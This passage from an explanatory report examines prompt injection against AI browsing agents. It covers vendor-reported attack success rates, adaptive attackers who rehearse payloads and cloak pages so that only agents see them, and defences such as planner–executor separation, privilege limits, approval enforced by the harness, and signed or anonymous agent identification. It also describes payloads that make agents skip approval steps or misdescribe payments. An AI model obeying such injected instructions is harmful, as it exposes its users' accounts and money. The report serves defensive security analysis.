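According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote these attacks. Indirect attacks, which put malicious instructions in content that an agent processes, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol. The averages for two other GPT-5.6 models were 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate, though the two sets of attacks may not be equally difficult.

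OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", but doesn't report what share of attacks still succeed or how hard the attackers tried.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI trained an attacker that tries malicious prompts on the Atlas browser agent in a simulation and uses the agent's responses to refine its approach. This resembles the loop in Nasr and colleagues' study, except that the vendor runs it first. ITPro reports that OpenAI also gave Atlas a model trained against such attacks and set up a process for fixing new flaws quickly. OpenAI still calls prompt injection an open challenge.

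In Anthropic's tests of a computer-use agent, attacks were more likely to succeed when the attacker could keep trying. VentureBeat reports that in a system card from February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. SuperAlign, a security blog, says these results come from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, with an automated attacker called Shade. In the same system card, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts against a coding agent that could use only terminal tools.

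If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would pass 78.6% after only eight attempts:

$$1 - (1-0.178)^8 \approx 0.79$$

The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while almost all of them failed in others. A user whose task resembles the more vulnerable scenarios is at greater risk than the average implies.

A website owner who buys the product can make the first 199 attempts in private and publish only the payload that worked. If that payload works again in the victim's session, the victim's first visit is more like the 200th attempt than the first. Against this attacker, 57.1% is a better guide to the risk than any figure for a single attempt. The rates don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because the companies used different attackers and tasks.

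### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A developer can also limit the damage from the payloads that do get through. These defences don't depend on hiding the agent or keeping the defence secret, so an attacker gains much less from knowing the product.

Zychlinski recommends splitting the agent into two models, a planner and an executor. The planner chooses actions and has the authority to carry them out. The executor reads web pages but has few privileges, and it returns structured data to the planner instead of the page itself. If the user wants the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon, the planner might request a list of airlines, departure times and prices. A hidden instruction to open the user's email might mislead the executor, but the executor has no access to email, and the list has no field that could carry the instruction to the planner.

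The page can still show a false price, just as SPLX's inflated résumé misrepresented a candidate. Attackers can also inject instructions again if the planner accepts free text, since a hotel description or customer review can contain an instruction even in a labelled field. A planner that has no information about a page will struggle with unexpected steps on the site, so developers will be tempted to let more text through.

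Zychlinski did not test this design, and Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the 12 defences they attacked. The strongest related evidence is that SPIDES blocked every attack in Zverev and colleagues' tests, as long as trusted sites labelled their content correctly.

A simpler defence is to restrict the agent's privileges, for example by keeping it out of the user's bank account. But an adaptive attacker will look for something the agent is still allowed to do. A €50 spending limit prevents a large theft, but it would not stop the fake $3 licence fee that Zscaler found. Limiting the total spent and who can receive money would help more than limiting each payment.

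Confirmation lets the agent keep its privileges but requires the user to approve risky actions. TechRepublic advises checking every tool call against what the user has authorised, and keeping human approval for payments, credentials, data exports and destructive actions. The harness should enforce this, because a payload that manipulates the model may also get it to skip the approval step. A rule in the prompt is not enough, since most of Hossen's attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded despite such a rule.

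The user also needs reliable information. If the model writes the confirmation message, a payload can make it describe a payment to a stranger as a booking fee, so the harness should show the actual recipient and amount. A cloaking server shows the user a harmless page and the agent a different one, so the harness should also show the page as the agent received it. Even then, people may get used to approving frequent requests without reading them, and PleaseFix got past some approval steps, so confirmation works best for a few serious actions.

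### The defences compared

The table assumes that each attacker controls a website. The judgements on delays, fixed procedures, prompts, training and filters come from direct tests. Those on shared fingerprints, honeypots and the planner–executor split rest mostly on reasoning, because researchers have not yet tested these defences against attackers who cloak pages for web agents.

| Defence | General knowledge | Specific knowledge | Adaptive attacker |
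|---|---|---|---|
| Removing automation signs | Good if no rare sign remains | Weak, because the product's habits remain | Weak once the attacker retrains |
| Randomising traits | Good if the traits agree, harmful if they don't | Delays recognition | Holds only if the whole disguise stays consistent |
| Making products look alike | No help | Good for browser traits, poor unless behaviour matches too | Untested |
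| Random delays or a fixed procedure | Little help, since they disguise only the model | Good until the attacker records new visits | Fails after retraining |
| Imitating agents or fetching pages twice | Good | Works only with the right product and model | Weak if the attacker recognises auditors or rarely shows the payload |
| Honeypot agents | Probably good | Good if they run the real product in a realistic setting | Weak if the attacker recognises the setting |
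| Prompts, training and filters | Stop many crude payloads | Weaker, because the attacker can practise | Most fail |
| Separating planning from page reading | Blocks unplanned actions, but not false data | The same | The same, unless free text reaches the planner |
| Restricting privileges | Blocks whatever the agent is not allowed to do | The same | The same, but the attacker works within the limits |
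| Confirmation enforced by the harness | Good if the user reads the request | The same | Weaker if the request looks routine |

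## Should an agent tell websites what it is?

A disguise that hides an agent from attackers also hides it from honest websites. An airline that wants to limit automated bookings, or charge for them, needs to know which agent is visiting. The agent's developer could have it announce itself, but every server it visits would receive the announcement. The operator of a hostile server could then learn the product's name from the first request, without having recorded any visits and before choosing which page to send.

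### Names, addresses and registries

The User-Agent string is the oldest way to declare an identity. According to Castle, a company that sells bot detection, OpenAI's GPTBot, Perplexity's PerplexityBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot all give their names there. These are crawlers, which collect pages but don't act for a user. Anyone can copy the string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) also points out that an agent built on Chromium may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

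A company can also publish the network addresses its bots use. This makes impersonation harder, because an impostor can put any name in a header but can't easily receive replies at someone else's address. OpenAI and Perplexity published such lists for their crawlers. At the time of Castle's test, Anthropic did not, and referred site owners to robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site owner wants crawlers to avoid. Address lists work poorly for small companies, which often rent cloud addresses that carry an earlier tenant's reputation. They can't identify an agent in the user's own browser, because it shares the user's address.

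Registries, such as Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, collect these details in one place. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also considering a standard "card" for each agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card that lists the agent's identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect, and its cryptographic keys. The site still needs proof that the visitor is the agent described on the card.

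### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is meant to supply that proof. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page shows that the working group began in October 2025 and planned to finish its authentication standard by April 2026. The specification, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, was still a draft in September.

Suppose an agent is about to open the airline's page of flights to Lisbon. Its maker has already created a pair of keys, kept the private one, and published the public one at a fixed address on its own domain. The agent's software writes a short message $m$ containing the airline's host name, the address of the maker's keys, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a label for the protocol. It then computes a signature from the message and the private key:

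$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, m)$$

The request goes out with three additional headers.

| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Where the maker publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input` | Which parts of the request the signature covers, the two times, the key's identifier and the label |
| `Signature` | The signature $\sigma$ |

The airline's server fetches the public keys from the address in the first header, unless it has a recent copy. It rebuilds $m$ from the request it received and checks that

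$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, m,\, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

The signature check fails if anyone has changed a signed part of the request. Meunier and Major distinguish a failed check from an "unverified" request, where the server couldn't decide whether the signature was valid, perhaps because the agent maker's key directory was offline. They advise site owners to treat an unverified request as neither trusted nor forged.

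Castle recorded a signed request from OpenAI's agent. The signature covered the host name, the path, the type of request and the address of the keys, which was on ChatGPT's domain. The User-Agent string described an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac. This meant the agent could get pages built for Chrome and still identify itself as OpenAI's to any server that read the other headers.

Any server, including a hostile one, can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature in its reply.

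### What a signature proves, and to whom

A valid signature proves that someone holding one of the keys published at that address signed those parts of the request. The agent could still be harmful, and its user may not have authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain when sites block the old one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them again.

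The proof also depends on the server checking which domain each key came from. An attacker could publish a key on their own domain, let a server fetch it, and then sign a request that names ChatGPT's domain. A server that stores keys without recording their source would accept the forgery. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the server would not have contacted its domain.

Anyone who obtains an agent's signature can reuse it until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. A signature that covers only the host name works for any page and any action on that host. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders, so the people most likely to see a signature are those who run the site or a proxy in front of it. A hostile site can't use the signature to pose as the agent elsewhere, because the host name would not match. A signature doesn't cover what the agent typed into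 a form unless the agent's maker adds a digest (a short code computed from the contents).

Any server that receives the request, including an attacker's, can read the declaration and verify it with the public keys. The attacker learns which company made the agent or which product it is, depending on how the maker organises its keys. The signature doesn't normally identify the model or its version, so an attacker who needs those still has to fingerprint the agent.

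Signatures help a cloaking attacker more than most detectors do. In the earlier example of 100 visits from agents and 9,900 from people, even the better detector showed the payload to about 10 people. If 60 of the agent visits were signed, a server that attacked only those 60 would reach no ordinary human visitors and would need no classifier.

Signatures also make cloaking harder to expose. An investigator can fake a User-Agent string but not a signature, so a server that attacks only visitors with ChatGPT's valid signature would show the investigator a harmless page. The investigator would have to use the real agent or get OpenAI's help. OpenAI could send an auditing crawler that signs with the agent's key, but a server that also checked browser traits might still distinguish the crawler from the agent.

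Meunier and Major list "Providing different content to bots" among the protocol's uses. A newspaper might send agents a plain version of an article without advertisements. An attacker who sends them a payload is technically doing the same thing, so the protocol can't allow one and prevent the other. Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself.

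### Which agents declare themselves

Castle tested four agents and found that only OpenAI's identified itself.

| Agent | Where it runs | Signed its requests | What else gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | Cloud | Yes | Small inconsistencies in the browser's settings |
| Browserbase | Cloud | No | Traces of the Playwright automation framework |
| Skyvern | Cloud | No | Missing fonts and other signs of a Linux server |
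| Perplexity's Comet | User's machine | No | Elements that its assistant adds to the page |

These results are weak evidence of which agents sign their requests in October 2026. The requests that Castle printed list Chrome 138 as the browser, a version released in mid-2025, and any of the four companies may have changed its practice since. Anyone with access to an agent can check by sending it to a server they control and looking for the three headers. Manus also appears to identify itself. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria suspected that it did when Cloudflare blocked it.

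Vendors have a commercial reason not to disclose what their agents are. Castle explains that a site can easily block an agent it can easily identify, and Browserbase and Skyvern advertise stealth as a feature. But sites may still be able to identify an agent that doesn't disclose what it is. Castle concluded that a site could tell Skyvern was automated but couldn't reliably identify it as Skyvern, whereas FP-Agent, which had trained on Skyvern's visits, did so from browser traits.

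### What honest sites would do with the answer

Site operators have practical reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria cite Cloudflare's figure that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. This traffic uses bandwidth and distorts visitor statistics, and publishers complain that bots take their content without sending them readers. Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" scheme lets publishers charge bots for access, but only if they can recognise them. According to the IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that announced the working group, both sites and bot operators also want protection from impostors who damage their reputations.

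Websites use robots.txt to ask bots not to visit certain pages, but Kang and colleagues cite studies that found widespread violations by AI bots. They also cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block AI bots, and Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity got around robots.txt by posing as ordinary users.

An honest site could also use a declaration to protect the agent's user. In Hossen's attack, where the agent presses "Approve access", a declaration would let the service ask the account's owner to confirm on their phone. A forum could send declared agents a version of each page that labels text from strangers, as SPIDES requires. Site operators would have to build these protections, and they have little reason to while most agents look like human visitors.

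The best argument for open identification is that developers should assume attackers will recognise an agent even if it doesn't identify itself. On this view, a developer should tell honest sites what the agent is and focus on limiting what it can do if it is misled.

### Sites that set traps for agents

Some operators want to recognise agents because the agents are attacking them. An attacker's agent has no reason to sign its requests, so these operators have to rely on fingerprints or bait. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, proposes defences of this kind against hostile agents driven by language models. The decoy services in *Say Shibboleth* serve a similar purpose.

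Sites can also defend themselves by cloaking, which means showing suspected bots different content from what people see. If a shop shows false prices to suspected scrapers, an honest shopping agent that doesn't identify itself may report those prices to its user, and neither would detect the error. A signature identifying the agent would let the shop exempt it. However, a site operator who objected to all agents could use the same signature to mislead them more reliably.

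### How much does a declaration give away?

Zychlinski's advice to blend in makes most sense for agents that attackers can't already recognise. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, a server could already identify ChatGPT Agent from its opening TLS message, so a hostile server would have learned little more from a signature.

A signature would reveal much more about Claude for Chrome, because it would identify the agent immediately, while a server might need minutes of its behaviour to tell it from similar agents. Agents of this kind also run in browsers where the user is already logged in, so a declaration reveals the most about the agents that can do the most damage if an attacker hijacks them.

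Signing is also harder for local agents. If the maker put one private key in every copy of its software, any customer could extract it and impersonate the agent. A separate key for each customer would avoid this, but sites could then use the key to track that customer, a risk that Meunier and Major warn about. The maker could instead sign each request on its own servers, but this would add a delay and let the maker see which sites the agent visits.

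A cloud agent that is already easy to identify therefore loses little by signing its requests to every site, and it may get better access. For an agent in the user's own browser, the risk of signing every request seems to outweigh the benefit, at least while indirect injections succeed as often as vendors report.

### Signing only for chosen sites

The protocol lets the client choose whether to sign a request, so an agent can sign requests to some sites and not others. The harness could keep a list of trusted sites, such as those where the user has an account, and sign only requests to them.

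This would work well against attackers who control only part of a page. Someone who posts a comment on a trusted forum can't see the request headers. An advertiser's server has a different host name, so it would receive an unsigned request. A hostile shop that is not on the list would have to rely on fingerprints to recognize the agent.

The harness must also refuse when an unlisted site asks for a signature, or a hostile site could get one by asking. Refusing reveals little, because a person's browser would not sign either. But an honest unlisted site that requires signatures would then turn the agent away, and this would probably happen most often with small sites. An attacker who breaks into a trusted site would still receive the declaration.

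Most of the necessary technology exists. OpenAI's agent has sent signed requests, and Cloudflare runs a demonstration server that checks such requests. However, Meunier and Major set no rules for choosing which sites an agent should identify itself to, and Castle doesn't report whether OpenAI's agent identified itself only to certain sites.

### Proving membership without giving a name

An agent could also prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to do this because they worry that sites will use names to discriminate against individual bots.

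The agent's operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets applicants, for example by checking that they are registered companies. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement. When the agent first visits a site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the agent holds a valid endorsement without showing the endorsement itself. The proof includes a number that depends on the endorsement $e$, the site and the current time period:

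$$n = f(e,\ \text{site},\ \text{period})$$

An agent that tries to register twice in one period produces the same number again, so the site can refuse the second registration. The number is different on every site, so two sites can't use it to match their records of an agent. After accepting the proof, the site gives the agent a credential with a usage limit. The agent uses this credential for later requests, and the site can't use it to link those requests to one another. Rescorla and Barnes add this second stage because zero-knowledge proofs of this general kind need too much computing power and bandwidth to repeat for every request.

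The site can then limit how many requests each agent makes, or admit only agents that take part in a payment scheme. It can't ban one product or audit what that product did, so the proposal would satisfy only some site operators.

It would also only partly solve the problem of hostile sites. If the anchor endorses only bots, the credential hides the product's name but confirms that the visitor is automated, which is enough for an attacker with a generic payload. An attacker who wants the exact agent can still use fingerprints, as Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge, and the credential makes those fingerprints more useful by removing the doubt about automation. In the earlier example, this would raise the attacker's confidence in its guess about the model from 60% to 75%.

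A credential can also reveal more about an agent when the anchor behind it endorses fewer products. If an anchor endorses three equally common products, the credential alone gives an attacker a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one. If the anchor endorses only one company's agents, the credential reveals the company's name. A hostile site could also change which anchors it accepts between visits and use the responses to work out which anchor endorsed the agent.

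Rescorla and Barnes describe a design rather than a running service, and warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. They also found that the protocol they build on does not appear to include the site in its version of $n$, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement on several sites. The working group's agenda for July 2026 (IETF, 2026) gave signed identity and anonymous authentication 40 minutes each. By September, the group had adopted Meunier and Major's draft, in which every signature identifies its signer.
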